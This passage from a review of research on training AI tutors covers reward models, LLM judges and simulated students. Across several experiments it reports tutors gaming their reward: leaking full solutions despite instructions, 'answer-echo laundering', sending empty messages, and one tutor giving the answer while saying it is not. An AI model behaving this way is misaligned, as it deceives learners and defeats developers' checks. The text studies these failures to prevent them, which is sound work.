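| Pairs of whole conversations (Chang and colleagues) | GPT-5.1 | 78% |
| Pairs of whole conversations (Chang and colleagues) | Their reward model | 82% |
| Pairs of single replies (Petukhova and colleagues) | GPT-5 | kappa 0.44 |
| Pairs of single replies (Petukhova and colleagues) | A small model trained to rate tutors | kappa 0.52 |
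| Help with handwritten problems (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-o4-mini with a rubric for each problem | correlation 0.73 |

These figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that judges work better with specific criteria or special training. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the scores of a standard judge without the problem-specific rubric correlated with experts' scores at only 0.63. Feedback on essays may be harder to judge, since essays have no worked solution to check against. *FeedEval* (2026), which proposes a specialised evaluator for essay feedback, describes the agreement between general LLM judges and experts as limited.

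People also disagree, which limits how well any judge can do. Petukhova and Kochmar's annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.72 overall and 0.62 on pairs with similar scores. Some disagreements about essay comments persisted after the teachers reviewed and explained their ratings, which suggests that these may reflect different views of teaching rather than carelessness.

Chang and colleagues' reward model agreed with teachers on 94% of pairs where one conversation was clearly better, but on only 69% of close pairs. The averages obscure this gap. Reinforcement learning compares conversations between the same tutor and the same simulated student, and many of those are probably close, so the reward model may be least reliable on the comparisons that training uses most.

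Agreement between two AI judges is also weak evidence that either is right, because two models can easily make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues found a correlation above 0.98 between two judges' scores, far higher than the 0.73 between their main judge and the experts.

A judge can reverse the meaning of a criterion. Petukhova and colleagues had GPT-5 and the small specialised model rate whether GPT-5's own replies gave the student something to do next. GPT-5 rated 76% of the replies as meeting this criterion, while the small model rated 20% as meeting it. The researchers read the replies and found that many contained the full solution, which GPT-5 had apparently counted as a clear next step. Training on that judgement would teach a tutor to give away answers, so the rubric should state that the next step has to be one the student takes.

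A reward model that does well on one test may not do well on another. An earlier one, from the tutoring benchmark MathTutorBench, told expert teachers' replies from novices' 84% of the time. That test was easy because the novices' replies were often as generic as "try again". The model was right 69% of the time on Petukhova and Kochmar's pairs and 51% of the time, no better than guessing, on Chang and colleagues' whole conversations.

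### Real students often ignore the hint

Every rubric in these experiments scores the tutor, but a hint only works if the student responds to it. The simulated students nearly always do. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption that students respond, using 9,490 conversations from nine datasets. An LLM judge scored how much the tutor guided the student, from 1 to 5, and how far the student followed that guidance, from −1 to 1. A student who answered the tutor's question would score near 1, and one who ignored it and demanded the solution would score below 0.

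| Setting | Average guidance | Average student response |
|---|---|---|
| Four tutoring benchmarks | 3.0 to 4.0 | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Three deployed chatbots designed to guide | 2.4 to 4.1 | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Two deployed chatbots not designed to guide | 1.4 to 1.7 | −0.07 to −0.02 |

The 0.68 comes from a selected set of conversations on Khan Academy's platform. The other two chatbots designed to guide students scored only 0.30 and 0.36. The judge's scores for students are approximate, since two people who checked a sample agreed with 79% of them, but the gap between benchmarks and real use is large. In the deployed chatbots, more guidance correlated weakly with more cooperation, at about 0.3.

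Chang and colleagues' simulated student was more varied than two older ones, but it showed frustration or disengagement in only 3% of its turns and went off topic in fewer than 2%. A tutor trained with such students gets little practice with one who types "just tell me", so its high score for guidance may overstate how well it would guide real people.

Neagu and colleagues argue that ignoring a hint isn't always bad for learning. A student may be avoiding work, but she may also have been stuck for hours and need one fact to continue, or have noticed a more useful question than the tutor's. The conversation alone often doesn't show which of these is true, and their measure of cooperation doesn't show whether cooperating helped. Message D earns the same rubric score whether the student then works out what the 3 multiplies or closes the window, so a developer has to look at what she does next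 to tell those cases apart.

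## Training experiments that reward the learner's next attempt

To learn which comments work better from what a student does next, a model needs to compare what the same student, at the same moment, would do after each one. A real student who has read the hint in message D can't then read the full solution in message C as if she had never seen the hint. Three teams have avoided this problem by using a model to simulate the student, which can receive five different comments on the same essay and start afresh each time.

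### Rewarding comments for better revisions

Nair, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Closing the Loop* with their method, PROF. Their data came from an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. Each student wrote a letter of 400 to 500 words to San Francisco's Board of Supervisors about a rise in the minimum wage, arguing against either a tax on automation or a ban on it. Three classmates commented on the letter by answering six set questions, and the student then revised it. Nair and colleagues collected 363 letters with their comments and revisions, and set aside 72 for testing.

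They trained two kinds of model on the other 291. A simulated student learned to produce the revised letter from the original and the classmates' comments, which GPT-3.5 had merged into a single comment. A comment writer, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, learned to imitate the classmates' comments.

1. The comment writer produces five different comments on each letter.
2. The simulated student revises the letter separately in response to each comment.
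3. GPT-4 grades the revised letters with the course's own marking rubric.
4. The comment that led to the best revision and the comment that led to the worst form a pair.
5. DPO makes the comment writer more likely to produce comments like the better one.

If the simulated student's letter gets 85 after a comment asking why employers would hire fewer workers, and 70 after a compliment on its tone, training would favour the question. Nair and colleagues ran three rounds of this, and the updated comment writer produced new comments each time. The rubric describes a good letter, so they never had to specify what a good comment contains.

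The comments changed in mostly sensible ways. Compliments became rarer with each round and suggestions generally became more common, although neither was part of the reward. This fits the 1996 review, in which feedback containing praise had weaker effects. GPT-4 rated the comments for teaching quality, and the average rose from 63.1 to 72.4 out of 100 in the best version. But GPT-4's ratings correlated at only 0.40 with those of two people who rated a sample of 21.

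The revised letters improved much less. Nair and colleagues trained the comment writer with a simulated student based on Llama 3 and tested it mainly with another based on GPT-3.5, so that exploiting the first student's quirks would not raise its test results. The table shows the average grade out of 100 with each student. The ranges cover three versions of the comment writer, which differed in how random the simulated student's revisions were during training.

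| Source of the comments | Grade with the simulated student used in training | Grade with the other simulated student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.6 | 77.0 |
| Comment writer before PROF | 73.9 | 79.4 |
| After one round | 75.0 to 76.3 | 77.9 to 80.0 |
| After three rounds | 75.4 to 76.1 | 77.8 to 79.4 |

With the simulated student used in training, all three versions ended 1.5 to 2.2 points above where they started. With the other simulated student, no version was better after three rounds than at the start, and the largest gain at any stage was only 0.6 points. We would expect this if the comment writer had mostly learned what works on one simulated student. The ranking of the first two rows also depends on which simulated student does the revising.

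GPT-4's grades are also rough. Their mean squared error against the course instructors' grades was 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a typical error of about 29 points out of 100, though Nair and colleagues consider this close. Random errors would partly cancel out over 72 letters, but a consistent bias toward certain wording would not, and the differences in the table are only a few points.

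Nair and colleagues also checked how realistic the simulated students were. For ten letters, one person counted the changes that followed the comments and the substantial changes that nobody had suggested. Real students averaged 4.5 changes that followed the comments and 1.4 that nobody had suggested. The simulated student used in training made 1.1 to 3.6 changes that followed the comments and 1.3 to 4.1 that nobody had suggested, depending on its randomness setting. The GPT-3.5 version never averaged more than 1.9 changes that followed the comments.

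Real students also produced better revisions than the simulated student did. Nair and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a simulated student who is hard to help gives the comment writer a harder test. But it may be hard to help for different reasons than a real student is. At its least random setting, the simulated student edited very little, and training led the comment writer to offer more explicit solutions and more advice about individual passages. At its most random setting, it made many stray changes, and training added far fewer solutions. The comment writer was adapting to a software setting that has no counterpart in a real student. Nair and colleagues strongly advise against replacing real students with such simulations.

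### Rewarding a predicted answer

*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025) simulates the student with a knowledge-tracing model, which estimates from a student's earlier answers how well they have mastered each skill. The model doesn't write the student's next answer, but predicts the probability that it will be correct, given the conversation so far and the tutor's latest message. When one tutor message that led to a correct answer is compared with one that led to a wrong answer, the model predicts a higher probability of a correct next answer for the former 76% of the time.

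The conversations came from MathDial, a dataset in which paid workers tutor students played by GPT-3.5. At each point in a conversation, Scarlatos and colleagues collected possible replies from the human tutor, GPT-4o and two small Llama models, and gave each reply a score:

s = λy + (1 − λ)r

Here y is the predicted probability of a correct answer, and r is GPT-4o's overall rubric score for the reply, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The rubric covers whether the reply is accurate, identifies the error, gives useful hints, withholds the final answer, encourages the student and helps them move forward. The weight λ, which Scarlatos and colleagues set to 0.5, balances the two parts. They paired two replies only if the scores differed by more than 0.1, to avoid training on near-ties. They first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate GPT-4o's replies, then trained it on 9,662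 of these pairs with DPO.

| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct next answer | Rubric score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama after imitating GPT-4o | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| Llama after DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

DPO raised the predicted chance of success by 18 percentage points, and the small model's rubric score almost matched GPT-4o's. However, the same model made the predictions for both the training and the test, whereas PROF at least included a check with a second simulated student. Two university students also ranked replies by how likely each was to lead the student to a correct answer. On average, they ranked the trained tutor's replies highest, but their rankings barely correlated with each other (0.06) or with the predictions (0.08).

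One of the test conversations suggests where the gain came from. In the problem, a shopkeeper buys strawberries at 50 dollars a dozen and sells them at 30 dollars a half-dozen, and the student has forgotten to subtract the cost. GPT-4o's reply worked out the profit on a half-dozen and asked for the new total, and its predicted success was 0.59. The trained tutor's reply asked what 50 divided by 2 is, and its predicted success was 0.84. Both replies got full marks on the rubric, so their combined scores would be about 0.80 and 0.92, far enough apart to form a training pair.

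Scarlatos and colleagues found that the trained tutor raised its predicted success mainly by asking for smaller, more concrete steps. Breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching, but a tutor that chooses the question can nearly always raise the success rate by choosing an easier one. The student who answered 14/3 would almost certainly get "What is 3 times 2?" right, but her answer wouldn't show whether she knew that the 3 multiplies both terms. Scoring her next attempt at the whole problem would be fairer.

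### Copying looks like success

If the rule scores the whole problem, it again favors message C, which gives the student a solution she can copy. In the invented scores for the four messages, C has a rubric score of 0.7 and a 100% chance of success on the same problem, while D has a rubric score of 0.8 and an 80% chance. With λ at 0.5, the rule gives C 0.85 and D 0.80.

C scores higher than D whenever λ is above one third. At 0.5, the two scores are too close to form a pair, so training would do nothing to discourage giving the answer. Above two thirds, the gap is large enough to form a pair, and training would teach the tutor to prefer C. A rubric that took off more marks for giving the solution could prevent this. If C's rubric score were 0.3, its total would fall to 0.65, and D would win by enough to form a pair. The preference for D would then come from the rubric, while the student's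 success would still favor C.

Real students also copy answers. In the Berkeley programming course, students applied the newer tutor's advice correctly more often when it gave away the answer, so a reward based on their next submission would have favoured comments that did this.

Copying is harder to notice in essays. If a student pastes in a well-written sentence from a comment, GPT-4 will grade it as part of her letter. In PROF's main test, comments in the style of classmates led to better revisions than GPT-4's comments did, despite scoring much lower on teaching quality. Nair and colleagues suggest that the classmates' style was more explicit, which makes revising easier but leaves the student less to work out. A grader could ignore any passage that overlaps with the comment, but that wouldn't catch a student who follows explicit instructions in her own words without understanding them.

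### Simulated students are too easy to correct

A tutor may also learn to say whatever changes the simulated student's answer, even if it wouldn't help a real student. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trace this risk to what they call the competence paradox. Developers ask a model that can solve the problem to act like someone who can't, but the model cannot unlearn the solution.

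Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether simulated students respond to the content of feedback. They told seven models to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer, then gave them feedback that addressed the misconception behind the answer, addressed a different misconception, or stated only that the answer was wrong. For the student who answered 14/3, the three kinds of feedback might be a question about the bracket, advice about dividing both sides, and "Wrong." The table shows how often three of the models switched to the correct answer on arithmetic problems.

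| Model playing the student | Feedback fits the misconception | Feedback fits a different one | Feedback says only "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% |

The better a model was at solving the problems, the less the content of the feedback mattered. Telling the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant made little difference. Their replies usually looked reasonable and included an explanation that addressed the feedback, so a developer reading the conversations might not notice anything wrong.

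Such a student is a poor source of reward. Suppose a tutor starts out equally likely to send a well-aimed hint or the word "wrong", and the rewards are the success rates in the last row, 0.96 for the hint and 0.93 for "wrong". With the same penalty for drifting as in the earlier examples (β = 0.1), the trained tutor would send the hint only 57% of the time. With the invented rates for real students, 0.8 and 0.4, it would send the hint 98% of the time.

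Do and colleagues then trained two small models to be more selective. They measured selectivity as the success rate after feedback that fit the student's misconception, minus the average of the other two rates. Fine-tuning on examples raised it by 0.09 to 0.56. But GPT-4o-mini wrote those examples under a rule that students correct themselves only when the feedback fits their misconception. Real students sometimes find their own mistake once they know there is one, so a perfectly selective student would be unrealistic too. Do and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, so it isn't clear what level of selectivity to aim for.

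### Comparisons with real students

Some of the researchers who trained the mathematics tutor later studied the simulated students that such training depends on. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee et al., 2026) used about 1,900 online chats between human tutors and middle-school students on the learning platform Eedi. At each point in a chat, a model wrote the student's next message, and the researchers compared it with what the student had actually written.

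When the real student made an error, models given only instructions to act like a student made the same error 1% to 3% of the time. Smaller models fine-tuned on real chats did so 5% to 8% of the time. Even a model given a summary of the student's behaviour in that same chat reproduced only 19% of the errors. Some mismatch is unavoidable because a real student might not make the same mistake twice, and Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the highest achievable score.

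The models given only instructions also answered correctly too often and wrote too much. One averaged 11 words per message, compared with four for real students and about two for a fine-tuned model. None of the methods captured how much students differ. Some real students were terse, some talkative and some consistently helpless, while each model produced much the same student every time.

Teachers have noticed similar problems. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of 88 studies of AI tutoring, cites a 2025 study by Martynova and others in which teachers tutored simulated students and found the students' attentiveness, language and emotions unrealistic. Unrealistic attentiveness could distort a reward directly, because a simulated student who reads every word will make good use of a long comment that a real student would skim.

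The evidence on how fast simulated students learn is more encouraging. *TutorGym* (2025) had language models learn from existing tutoring software. Their learning curves, which show how performance changes with practice, were "remarkably human-like". In the Eedi chats, Scarlatos and colleagues used another model to estimate how each message changed the student's mastery of the relevant skills. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match between the changes for simulated and real students was about 0.88 for fine-tuned models and 0.81 to 0.84 for models with only instructions. Both sets of changes are estimates, since nobody tested what the students knew. A simulated class could also improve at a realistic speed while learning as much from bad hints as from good ones, and a reward depends on the difference between them.

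### Simulated students trained on real records

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated students more realistic by training them on the records of real people. They first trained a model on the pooled records of many learners, then adapted a copy to each individual. In chess, the adapted copies predicted a player's actual move 52% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4, which was given a description of the player's past games, and 45% for a specialised program for predicting human moves. The advantage was smaller in mathematics, where the adapted copies chose the same answer as the student 64% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4.

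They then used the pooled chess model to train a tutor. The tutor comments on a real player's mistake, the simulated player chooses a new move, and the chess engine Stockfish measures how much better the new move is than the old one. Eight competitive players rated comments from the trained tutor and two other tutors.

| Reward used in training | Comments with no misleading error | Quality of guidance (1 to 5) | Fit to the student (1 to 5) |
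|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Moves by GPT-5.4 acting as the player | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Moves by the trained simulated player, plus two checks | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Human players rated the tutor trained with the new simulated player better on all three measures. But its reward included two checks that the other tutors' rewards lacked. One penalised comments that misdescribed the board, and the other rewarded the intended teaching style. These checks target accuracy and fit to the student, the two measures with the clearest gains. Yang and colleagues credit the simulated player for this as well, because both checks use its internal representations. Still, the players didn't rate a tutor trained without the checks, so we can't tell how much the simulated moves contributed. The tutor trained with GPT-5.4 made slightly more misleading errors than the untrained one,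 but the difference is about three ratings out of 74.

The simulated player's response to advice is also less well tested than its ordinary moves. After reading guidance, it switched to the recommended move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4, and Yang and colleagues count a higher rate as better. But the records are of games played without coaching, so a language model wrote the guidance and the engine supplied the move the player was supposed to make next. The simulated player therefore learned to play the best move after advice, and nobody knows how often the real players would have found it. An amateur given only a leading question might often miss it.

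### What would validate a simulated student?

Adak and colleagues distinguish three checks on a simulated student: whether it makes errors and asks for help as real students do, whether its level of knowledge matches theirs, and whether it reacts as they do to different actions by the tutor. The last matters most for a reward, because training depends on how comments compare with one another. A simulated student that makes too few errors overall could still rank comments correctly, while one that reproduces a student's errors perfectly could respond to every comment in the same way.

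Researchers could test whether simulated students react to comments as real students do. They would pick some common mistakes, write several comments on each, randomly assign the comments to real students who make those mistakes, and record the students' next attempts. They would then give simulated students the same comments and count how often the same comment in a pair worked better for both groups. If 80% of real students succeed after one comment and 60% after another, researchers would need about 80 students per comment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large homework platform could run this test for many pairs of comments.

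*How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) notes that studies using simulated learners to judge feedback have generally not compared those judgments with real learners' evaluations. Its own experiments concern learners' opinions of feedback. A simulator that matched those opinions would help a developer predict approval, but the match wouldn't validate a reward based on the learner's next attempt.

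Researchers would need to validate the simulated student again after training, using the trained tutor's own comments, because training changes the comments. A simulated student that ranks teachers' comments correctly may misjudge the unusual ones a tutor learns to write for reward. Testing on a second simulated student is easier, and it caught a real problem in PROF. It would be less useful if both models worked out the answer themselves whenever they saw a correction. Scarlatos and colleagues recommend A/B tests with real students before any wide release. These tests could show that a tutor doesn't help, even if every simulated student had responded well to it.

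A developer whose tutor is already in use could also train it on real students' responses instead of simulated ones. The Berkeley course recorded what each student submitted after each comment. If the developer randomly varied the comments among students with the same bug, such records would provide training pairs. The responses would be real, but the tutor would still have an incentive to give away answers, since real students can copy message C as easily as simulated ones can. To test whether students understood the message, the developer would have to take it away and set a new problem.

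## Training experiments that reward a test taken without help

Researchers at ETH Zurich have trained AI tutors by rewarding them for how well a simulated student does on a test after a whole conversation. In their 2025 experiment, the student could still see the tutor's messages during the test. In a 2026 experiment, the student got a new problem and could no longer see those messages. Training a tutor at all is unusual in this field, and Adak and colleagues found it in only 15 of the 88 studies they reviewed.

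### TutorRL: a test with the tutor's words in view

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model using a method later known as TutorRL. The simulated student was a Llama model. It worked on math problems with a single numerical answer, which it got right about a quarter of the time without help.

For each problem, the tutor and student held eight separate conversations. After each one, the student wrote eight solutions to the problem, with the conversation still in its context. The share of correct solutions was the main part of the reward.

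A tutor can score well on this test by stating the answer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues therefore had an LLM judge check whether the tutor had given too much away, and whether its messages were short and left most of the talking to the student. If the judge rejected the conversation on either count, they subtracted a penalty, λ:

reward = share of correct solutions − λ (if rejected)

They trained tutors with several values of λ and tested them on 500 new problems.

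| Tutor | Rise in the student's success (percentage points) | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training without a penalty tripled answer leakage, although the tutor was instructed never to reveal the answer. The student's success also rose most with this tutor, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have chosen it. Larger penalties generally reduced both leakage and success, but unevenly, probably because training runs differ by chance.

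The invented scores for the student who answered 14/3 show why the penalty λ is hard to set. The full solution in message C gives her a 100% chance of solving the same problem, so its reward is 1 − λ. The hint in message D gives her an 80% chance, so its reward is 0.8. The hint therefore earns more if λ is above 0.2. On a harder problem, where a hint works only 30% of the time, λ has to exceed 0.7.

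A very large penalty would address both problems, but judges make mistakes, and a tutor penalized heavily for each rejection may stop giving useful help that looks a little like an answer. For comparison, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested Google's LearnLM 2.0, which gave away the solution in 0.9% of conversations but raised the student's success by only 4.3 points. They suggest that it holds back too much when a student needs direct guidance.

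Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present one conversation as an example of good guidance, although the tutor gives the student a wrong answer. The student meant to press the squaring key on a calculator but pressed the square-root key and got 9. The number entered must have been 81, so the correct result is 81², or 6,561. The tutor, trained with λ = 0.75, tells the student that the answer is 81, adds that "we're not giving the answer away", and asks what the answer is. The student says 81, and the tutor congratulates him on working it out on his own.

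### EDUARDO: a new problem and the student's own notes

Macina and colleagues argue that TutorRL's difficulty comes from its test. As long as telling the student the answer raises the main reward, the penalty for telling has to counteract that reward. Their method, EDUARDO, changes what the student can gain from being told.

Macina and colleagues tested the student on a near-transfer problem instead of the one it discussed. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each original problem and solved the new version without seeing the intended answer. The researchers kept the new version only if Gemini's answer matched the intended one. They also rejected new versions that were much easier or harder for the simulated student than the original. This left 8,671 pairs of problems. In one pair, the original problem says that m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0 and asks for m² − 2m + 1, which is 8. The new one says that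 r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0 and asks for r² − 5r + 10, which is 14. The student can solve the new problem by reusing the equation in the same way, but not by remembering the answer 8.

Before the test, a program also replaces every message from the tutor with the word "(hidden)", but the student can still see its own messages.

Suppose the student who answered 14/3 gets 5(x + 1) = 20 as her test. If she replied to message C with "OK, thanks", her notes contain nothing useful. If she replied to message D with "It multiplies the x and the 2, so 3x − 6 = 12", her notes contain a worked step she can imitate.

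A tutor can get around this by giving the student the solution and asking her to repeat it, which puts the solution into her notes. Macina and colleagues saw tutors do this during development and named it "answer-echo laundering". Other tutors sent messages with no content and were rewarded for what the student worked out alone.

### Two conditions that every conversation must meet

Macina and colleagues added two pass-or-fail conditions to deal with such shortcuts. A language model checks the conversation against each condition three times, and the majority verdict counts.

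The first condition is that the tutor must not give away the solution. The tutor fails if it states the final answer before the student has, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or sets out so much of the solution that only arithmetic remains. This applies even if the tutor phrases its help as a question. Message C fails because it states that x = 6. Message D should pass, but a series of questions like "What is 3 times 2?" could fail by leaving only arithmetic. This matters because Scarlatos and colleagues rewarded a tutor for the student's predicted next answer, and the tutor raised its score largely by asking smaller questions.

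The other condition is that everything the tutor says must be correct. A tutor also fails it by confirming a wrong step, rejecting a right one, or letting a student's mistake stand until the end of the conversation. The judge includes other rules in this condition, such as one against asking the student to repeat what the tutor has said. The calculator conversation would break several of these rules.

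A conversation that fails either condition gets a reward of −0.2, however well the student does on the test. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had already used a similar penalty, replacing the whole reward with −1 whenever a judge rejected the conversation. With that penalty, their tutor leaked the solution in 5.3% of conversations and raised success by 12.6 points. EDUARDO's main novelty is therefore the test. Macina and colleagues expected the test to make the size of the penalty less critical, and they used −0.2 for all four model sizes they trained.

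### Calculating the reward

The simulated student attempts each new problem 16 times before any tutoring and 16 times after the conversation. Call the shares of correct answers p_pre and p_post. If the student improves, the normalised learning gain is

g = (p_post − p_pre) / (1 − p_pre)

The denominator is the most the student could still gain, so g is the fraction of that possible gain the student achieved. A student who goes from 0.40 to 0.55 has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so g is 0.25. A student who goes from 0.80 to 0.85 has gained 0.05 out of a possible 0.20, so g is also 0.25. If the student does worse after the conversation, g is just the difference between the two scores. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 gives −0.10, whereas dividing by the possible gain would give −0.50.

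The physicist Richard Hake popularised this measure in 1998 for comparing courses whose students started with different amounts of knowledge. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) examined test scores from 4,551 students in 89 university courses and found that the measure favours groups with high starting scores. This can happen because, as in the two examples above, a gain of 5 points for the stronger student counts as much as a gain of 15 for the weaker one.

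Noise is the more practical problem for training. One extra correct answer out of 16 raises p_post by 0.0625, which adds about 0.07 to g if the student started at 0.10 but 0.25 if the student started at 0.75. A single lucky answer on an easy problem can therefore look like a successful lesson. The effect is limited because Macina and colleagues rejected rewritten problems that the student could already solve more than 75% of the time. Training also compares conversations about the same problem, so dividing by the room left for improvement mainly changes how much each problem counts.

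The last part of the formula is a discount for long-windedness, which applies only to positive gains. Each message has a budget of 150 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one), and the model's private reasoning before each message has a budget of 512. A message of t tokens that exceeds its budget, T, is multiplied by

1 / (1 + ((t − T)/T)²)

A message of 225 tokens keeps 80% of its value, and one of 300 tokens keeps half. The discount for the whole conversation is an average weighted toward long messages, so a tutor can't avoid the penalty for a lecture by adding short replies. If every message had 300 tokens and the reasoning stayed within its budget, a gain of 0.25 would earn a reward of 0.125.

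The reward counts any drop in the student's success rate in full, so a tutor can score lower by teaching badly than by handing over the solution. A conversation that meets both conditions but lowers the success rate from 0.50 to 0.25 scores −0.25, while handing over the solution scores −0.2.

### Telling and teaching earned the same reward

Macina and colleagues retrained their smallest tutor, which has four billion parameters, leaving out one part at a time to find out what each contributed. They tested every version on 494 new problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not used in the reward, rated the teaching in each whole conversation from 1 to 5.

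| Version | Normalised gain on the new problem | Conversations with a handover | Teaching (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 3.66 |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% | 2.80 |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 3.18 |
| Tested on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 2.72 |

Removing the two conditions nearly doubled the rate of handovers, from 31% to 61%, but hardly changed the gain. The 95% confidence intervals for the gain overlap almost completely (0.21 to 0.29 with the conditions, 0.20 to 0.27 without), while those for handovers are far apart. So even a test on a new problem, with the tutor's words hidden, did not distinguish teaching from giving the answer.

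The tutor kept giving away solutions because of how the training algorithm uses scores. It compares 16 conversations about the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose the tutor gives the solution in eight of them and asks questions in the other eight, and every conversation produces a gain of 0.25. All 16 score the average, so neither approach is reinforced over the other. If the conversations where the tutor gives the solution score −0.2 instead, the average falls to 0.025. Those conversations are now below average and the ones with questions are above it, so the tutor gives the solution less often.

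It is less obvious why the student gained as much from being told. Macina and colleagues report that its gain levels off at about 0.24 whether it constructs the answer or copies it. One likely reason is that this student is a language model whose parameters never change, so it has no memory apart from the text in front of it. A person who copies a solution and a person who works it out may have identical notebooks, but they will probably remember different amounts a week later. The model has only its notes, so it knows the same amount either way if the notes are the same. Hiding the tutor's words therefore helps only if the student hasn't copied them.

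The student also gained a good deal without any teaching. Before training, the smallest tutor spent so long on private reasoning that 70% of its messages reached the student blank, and the student still gained 0.10. Just writing down its thoughts about a similar problem seems to have helped. A tutor can therefore earn much of the reward by keeping the student writing, which makes the reward less useful for distinguishing good tutors from bad ones.

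The new problem did affect behaviour. When Macina and colleagues tested the student on the original problem instead, handovers rose to 47% even with both conditions in force. The low rate of 13% in the version that could see the tutor's words is harder to interpret, because 27% of that tutor's messages were blank and so couldn't contain a handover. Each version was trained only once, at one model size, so some of these differences could be due to chance in training, though the doubling of handovers is the least likely to be.

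### Blocking the answer before the student sees it

*Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept TutorRL's test, in which the student solves the same problem with the conversation in view, but added a checker that blocks any tutor message containing the final answer. When the checker blocks a message, the tutor gets a scripted reply such as "Don't directly show me the answer."

The simulated students also differ in the kind of teaching they accept. One wants the problem broken into steps, another wants two approaches compared, and each blocks messages that don't suit it. The tutor has to work out what the student wants from its complaints. The students solved 36% of the test problems without help, 48.6% after tutoring by the untrained model, 52.7% after tutoring by a model trained with the TutorRL method, and 69.0% after tutoring by Sherpa's tutor.

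Xu and colleagues then tried subtracting a penalty from the tutor's reward whenever a message was blocked. The tutor's average teaching score on MathTutorBench fell from 79.2% to 70.6% with a penalty of 0.25 per blocked message, and to 66.0% with a penalty of 0.5. Xu and colleagues conclude that penalties based on predefined criteria stop a tutor from generalising, which seems to contradict EDUARDO's finding that the tutor needs a penalty for telling.

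The two results are compatible because a blocked message in Sherpa already puts the tutor at a disadvantage. It can't help the student, it uses up one of a limited number of turns, and it counts as zero reward in training. If other conversations earned 0.4 at the same point, the blocked message is 0.4 below average, and an extra penalty punishes the tutor again for the same message. In EDUARDO, a handover reaches the student and raises its score, so without the two conditions nothing would discourage the tutor from using one.

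Sherpa's rule is also much looser. It blocks only the final answer and allows worked steps. In the algebra example, a tutor could send the student everything in message C except "x = 6", and she would only have to divide 18 by 3. Because the test uses the same problem and leaves the accepted messages in view, part of the rise to 69.0% may come from such help.

Training also made the Sherpa tutor worse at locating students' mistakes. On MathTutorBench, it located them correctly 30% of the time, down from 37% before training. The tutor trained with the TutorRL method did so 19% of the time. Neither reward depended directly on finding the mistake, and a tutor can often lead a student to the right answer by starting the problem again, which is less useful to a student who wants to know what was wrong with her attempt.

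### How EDUARDO did on other tests

Since the gain barely distinguishes good tutors from bad ones, Macina and colleagues base their claims about quality on other tests. In two of them, the AI tutor takes over partway through recorded conversations from MathDial, where the students were simulated, and Eedi, where they were real. A reward model that Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) trained for *MathTutorBench* compares the AI tutor's message with what the human tutor wrote at that point. The table shows how often the AI tutor's message scored higher.

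| Tutor | MathDial, before training | MathDial, after | Eedi, before training | Eedi, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 30% | 78% | 39% | 72% |
| 9 billion | 38% | 82% | 57% | 78% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 71% | 66% | 67% |
| 27 billion | 82% | 89% | 84% | 82% |

The two smaller tutors improved most, although part of their improvement may come from learning to finish their reasoning in time to reply. The 14-billion-parameter tutor hardly changed on either test. The largest tutor improved on MathDial and scored slightly lower on Eedi, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It still did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 75% and 79% on the two tests.

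These percentages depend on the same reward model that did no better than guessing on Chang and colleagues' conversations. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues also object that the model learned in training to score replies that guide the student above replies that give the answer, whatever the situation. A tutor trained never to give solutions would probably score well with this model.

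On the full MathTutorBench, which also tests whether a tutor can find and correct mistakes, the largest EDUARDO tutor scored 0.79 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.80. The EDUARDO tutor's ability to solve problems was unchanged, and unlike Sherpa's tutor, the EDUARDO models largely kept their ability to diagnose mistakes.

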